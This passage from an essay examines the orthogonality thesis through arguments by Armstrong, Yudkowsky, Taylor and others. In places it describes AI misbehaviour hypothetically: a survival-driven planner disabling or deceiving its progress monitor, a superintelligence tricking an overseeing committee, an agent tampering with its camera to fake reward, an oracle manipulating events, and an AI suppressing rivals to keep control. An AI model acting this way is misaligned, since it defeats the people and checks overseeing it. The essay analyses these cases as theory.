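These examples all support claim (b). Claim (c) requires an intelligent agent that has the goal as its own final goal. Armstrong tries to produce one by putting the gunman and the threatened person inside the same AI. One part, which can be quite simple, measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the other part if there is too little. The other part is an intelligent planner that wants above all to survive. Nobody outside the AI is coercing it, and the AI as a whole works towards G. Armstrong adds that a humanlike planner would soon adopt G as its own goal, as hostages sometimes come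 to share their captors' aims.

A planner that only wants to survive could also disable the part that measures progress, or feed it false measurements, and a more intelligent planner would be better at both. The combined AI might therefore keep goal G only while its planner isn't too clever, and the orthogonality thesis denies that kind of limit. Armstrong accepts a similar limit for a related arrangement, in which a committee of human-level AIs checks a superintelligence's work. If the superintelligence can trick the committee, the committee can't keep it working for G.

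In Yudkowsky's argument, aliens pay a planner to make paperclips, so no gunman is needed. The planner has to answer two factual questions: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces a lot. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same two questions, but it wouldn't have to wonder whether the aliens will pay or what to spend the money on. It should therefore be able to do at least as well as the paid planner.

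If each paperclip earns a million dollars, the policy that produces the most paperclips also earns the most money, so a single search finds the best policy for both the planner who wants money and the agent that wants paperclips. When results are uncertain, the two may choose differently. Suppose they can take 100 paperclips for certain or an even chance of 210 or none. A cautious planner might take the 100, because a second hundred million dollars would add little to its life. An agent that counts only paperclips would gamble, since the gamble produces 105 on average. This difference doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because the agent that wants paperclips gets more of them on average.

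Wanting only paperclips wouldn't make the agent incurious or careless either. If scientific research would lead to more paperclips, the agent has a reason to do it. Anyone who predicts that the agent will fall behind more curious ones is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips, and an agent at least as intelligent as that person could find it too.

Keeping the goal might be harder than pursuing it. A paid planner only needs to keep wanting money, but an agent that wants paperclips has to make sure that it still wants them after it improves itself, and that any successor it builds wants them too. Yudkowsky would count it as evidence against the thesis if any goal except kindness turned out to be especially hard to preserve, so he doesn't let defenders treat this as part of the ordinary difficulty of making paperclips.

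He replies that an agent judges changes to itself by its present goal. If somebody offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. The agent therefore has a reason to preserve its goal, but it may not be able to. Yudkowsky reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals can stay stable in powerful AIs, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them.

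The step from (b) to (c) is therefore plausible but not automatic. It is easiest to make for simple agents that don't change themselves, such as the machine in the row that runs value iteration before every move. A critic can still deny that this machine wants anything, but would then be disagreeing about what wanting requires rather than whether intelligence limits an agent's goals.

### Goals that AIXI cannot take

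AIXI cannot accept every goal. Armstrong's draft said that it works for any "utility function", but a commenter objected that it can maximise only something it calculates from its sense data, such as a reward it receives. The published paper says "reward signal" instead and applies only to goals that someone can measure.

The difference matters when an agent can interfere with its own senses. Suppose the machine in the row has a camera that reads the number painted on the floor, and the machine gets a reward whenever the camera reads a 4. If the machine could tape a picture of a 4 over the lens, AIXI would assign that the same value as going to position 4. Value iteration with a map wouldn't, because its reward line refers to positions, not pictures.

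This is hard to fix because AIXI considers every kind of program that fits its observations. One program may keep track of atoms, and another may describe the world in a way nobody has thought of. The programs have no common place where AIXI could look up, say, how many diamonds exist. Yudkowsky makes this point about AIXI-tl, a version that a computer with enormous but finite resources could run. AIXI-tl can maximize its reward signal, but it would be difficult to give it the goal of creating huge diamonds.

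Yudkowsky doesn't regard AIXI-tl as a counterexample, because some other design could have the goal. But Armstrong's argument needs a designer that wants G itself. If G is about diamonds rather than pictures of diamonds, AIXI can't be that designer. The supercomputer outside the universe is a better candidate because it calculates real events, although someone would still have to tell it which arrangements of atoms count as diamonds.

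### A goal that defeats its builder

The thesis covers only goals that describe a result and leave open how an agent reaches it. Yudkowsky therefore excludes goals that concern how an agent pursues them, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

A simpler example is the goal that no one ever plans for this goal. We can call it goal P. The world meets it if no person, machine or other process ever tries to work out how to achieve it. Suppose nobody outside the four-position row has thought about P, and someone needs a table for it:

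- If coin tosses fill in the table, the world meets P whichever of the 16 tables comes up.
- If a builder takes P as its goal and works out which table is best, the world fails to meet P whichever table the builder picks, because working it out was already planning for P.

In both cases the entries make no difference, so every table is optimal and claim (a) is trivially true. But no builder can deliberately serve P, even with more intelligence or computing power, so claim (b) fails. Yudkowsky's SHA512 goal differs from P because it is too hard for anyone to compute, while someone who has never heard of P achieves it without effort. If aliens offered a million dollars for achieving P, anyone who tried to think of a way to earn the money would fail to get it.

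Armstrong's designer also fails, because it plans for P as soon as it starts to design an agent for P. Yet many things, such as stones, do nothing to spoil P, so the designer's failure doesn't always show that nothing suitable exists.

The problem comes from the word "ever". If the goal were that no one plans for it after noon, a builder could spend the morning arranging for everyone, including itself, to forget about it. On claim (c), an agent could perhaps want P, much as someone may want to stop thinking about a song, but acting on that wish would always defeat it.

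Goal P is a counterexample to the claim that a builder can serve literally any goal. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can concede this with little change to their position. Armstrong's version already excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and he could naturally exclude goals about the agent's planning too.

### Values that change with intelligence

Other critics think the orthogonality thesis goes wrong even for ordinary goals. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor argues that an agent's intelligence and values aren't separate parts. She expects greater intelligence to change an agent's values without making all agents agree. She rejects the strong form of the thesis, which says an agent that pursues a goal need be no more complicated than the goal requires. She also rejects the opposite view, that all final goals converge as intelligence increases.

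One of Taylor's arguments is that agents express their goals in terms of what they think exists. A person knows what a paperclip is for everyday purposes. A far more intelligent agent might describe the world in terms of undiscovered physics, and would have to decide what counts as a paperclip in those terms. Taylor knows of no satisfactory method for translating an old goal into a new picture of the world. She suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence and become less natural above it.

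Another argument is that a change in values can have the same effect on choices as a change in beliefs. Suppose one walker thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to her if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, so its average value to her is 1/3 × 6 − 2/3 × 1 = 4/3. A second walker thinks the chance of rain is 1 in 2 but cares half as much about what happens in the rain. For him the umbrella is worth 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1. Every option is worth three quarters as much to him as to her, so they always make the same choice.

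An observer therefore can't tell from their choices what each believes and what each values. Intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so Taylor doubts that values can be independent of it. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, but she also applies it to the paid planner. The aliens' offer gives the planner a strange belief, which affects its choices as a strange value would. As the planner becomes more intelligent, its beliefs about which aliens will pay, and for what, will change. She expects the corresponding value to change similarly.

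Taylor doesn't dispute claim (a) and basically accepts the reasoning about paid planners that supports (b). She mainly disputes the strong form of claim (c), and she somewhat doubts the weak form. Defenders can reply that her walkers show what an observer can't tell, not how an agent works inside. Value iteration keeps its map separate from its reward line, so correcting the map doesn't change the reward line. An agent that simply wants paperclips also has no beliefs about alien paymasters to revise, although it still has to decide what counts as a paperclip.

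Taylor doubts that such a neat separation would hold in very powerful systems. She mentions several simple designs that go wrong in theory, including an oracle that manipulates events so that its predictions come true. These examples are a good reason to distrust simple designs, including Armstrong's combination of an Oracle and an agent, but they don't show that every design would fail. In a comment on her post, Wei Dai replied that her view makes little practical difference, because if superintelligent AIs can end up with different values and we would want only some of them, getting those values right is as important as ever.

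### Selection for intelligence

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the LessWrong user lumpenspace concedes more than Taylor by granting that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. But the essay goes further than Taylor in denying that intelligence is a "neutral engine" that people can attach to any goal. It predicts that an AI that reflects on itself and keeps improving won't stay devoted to a crude goal it picked up in training.

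The argument relies on competition. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has to keep translating between physics and the everyday idea of bent wire, which takes computing power. It also has to refuse changes that would make it more capable but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake has to do neither, so it should eventually win. Human history offers some support for the idea that goals grow along with intelligence, since an urge to explore the next valley has developed into a project to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

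How much a handicap matters depends on its size and on how long the race lasts. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources and keep doubling them, but the one that wants paperclips is 1% slower. When its rival has doubled 100 times, it has doubled 99 times and has half as much. After 1,000 of the rival's doublings, it has about a thousandth as much. A small handicap would therefore decide a very long race but might hardly affect a short one.

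The essay calls this the real crux, because an AI with a crude goal might defeat all its rivals early and then stop new ones from appearing. It answers that keeping control forever would demand more and more intelligence. But an AI that wanted paperclips could meet that demand by treating intelligence as a means to making them.

According to the essay, it would be contradictory for an AI to be reflective enough to defeat everyone else yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the AI could notice this and keep pursuing the goal, just as people still enjoy cake after learning that their taste for sugar evolved.

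This argument is consistent with claims (a) and (b), and with the possibility stated in (c). It is a forecast about which agents will last, and it could be right even if the orthogonality thesis is true. Lumpenspace lists observations that would count against the forecast, such as increasingly capable models that keep their exact training goals while their picture of the world changes completely. In 2012, a commenter on Armstrong's draft similarly suggested that an AI with a strange goal might be possible but unstable, so that any slight change in its values would soon lead it to a different goal. In that case, such an AI would exist only if someone deliberately built it that way.

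### Values as a guide to what matters

Francis Heylighen objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an agent needs values to be intelligent, because values direct its attention. An agent that first formed a neutral picture of the world and then evaluated every possible plan would never finish. In chess, with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, there are 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences to consider, and the possibilities in the real world have no such limit. This is a version of the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI research about how an agent can tell what is relevant without checking everything.

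Heylighen concludes that a single fixed goal can't direct an intelligent agent in the real world, because calculating what would best serve that goal is physically impossible. Living things instead have many values that partly conflict, such as hunger and fear. Each immediately rules out many options, and a different one can take over when circumstances change.

This challenges claim (b) outside small worlds, and claim (c) for agents with one overriding goal. It doesn't affect (a), since a best table can exist even if nothing could find it. Heylighen is right that no builder can find the best actions for a realistic goal by checking every possibility. But this applies equally to kind, cruel and pointless goals, so it doesn't show that intelligence suits some goals better than others.

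Intelligent action also doesn't require the best possible plan. AlphaZero pursued a single goal, winning, and never came close to examining 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. It learned from its own games which moves were worth examining, so what it treated as relevant depended on its goal. Heylighen accepts that computing power helps a great deal in well-defined areas such as chess but thinks open-ended problems are different. We can't tell from chess whether an agent with one goal could learn what is relevant in the world at large.

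Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots. He calls them "allotelic", meaning their goals come from their users. They learn human values along with human knowledge because people's writing contains both. He says that if someone asked such a model to design a system to make as many paperclips as possible, it would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

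But a system that takes its goals from its users is a planner that serves other people's goals, as claim (b) describes. Heylighen himself says that developers must train these models to refuse requests for bomb instructions, blackmail notes and ways to break into computer systems. The models wouldn't need this training if their knowledge always came with the values to use it well.
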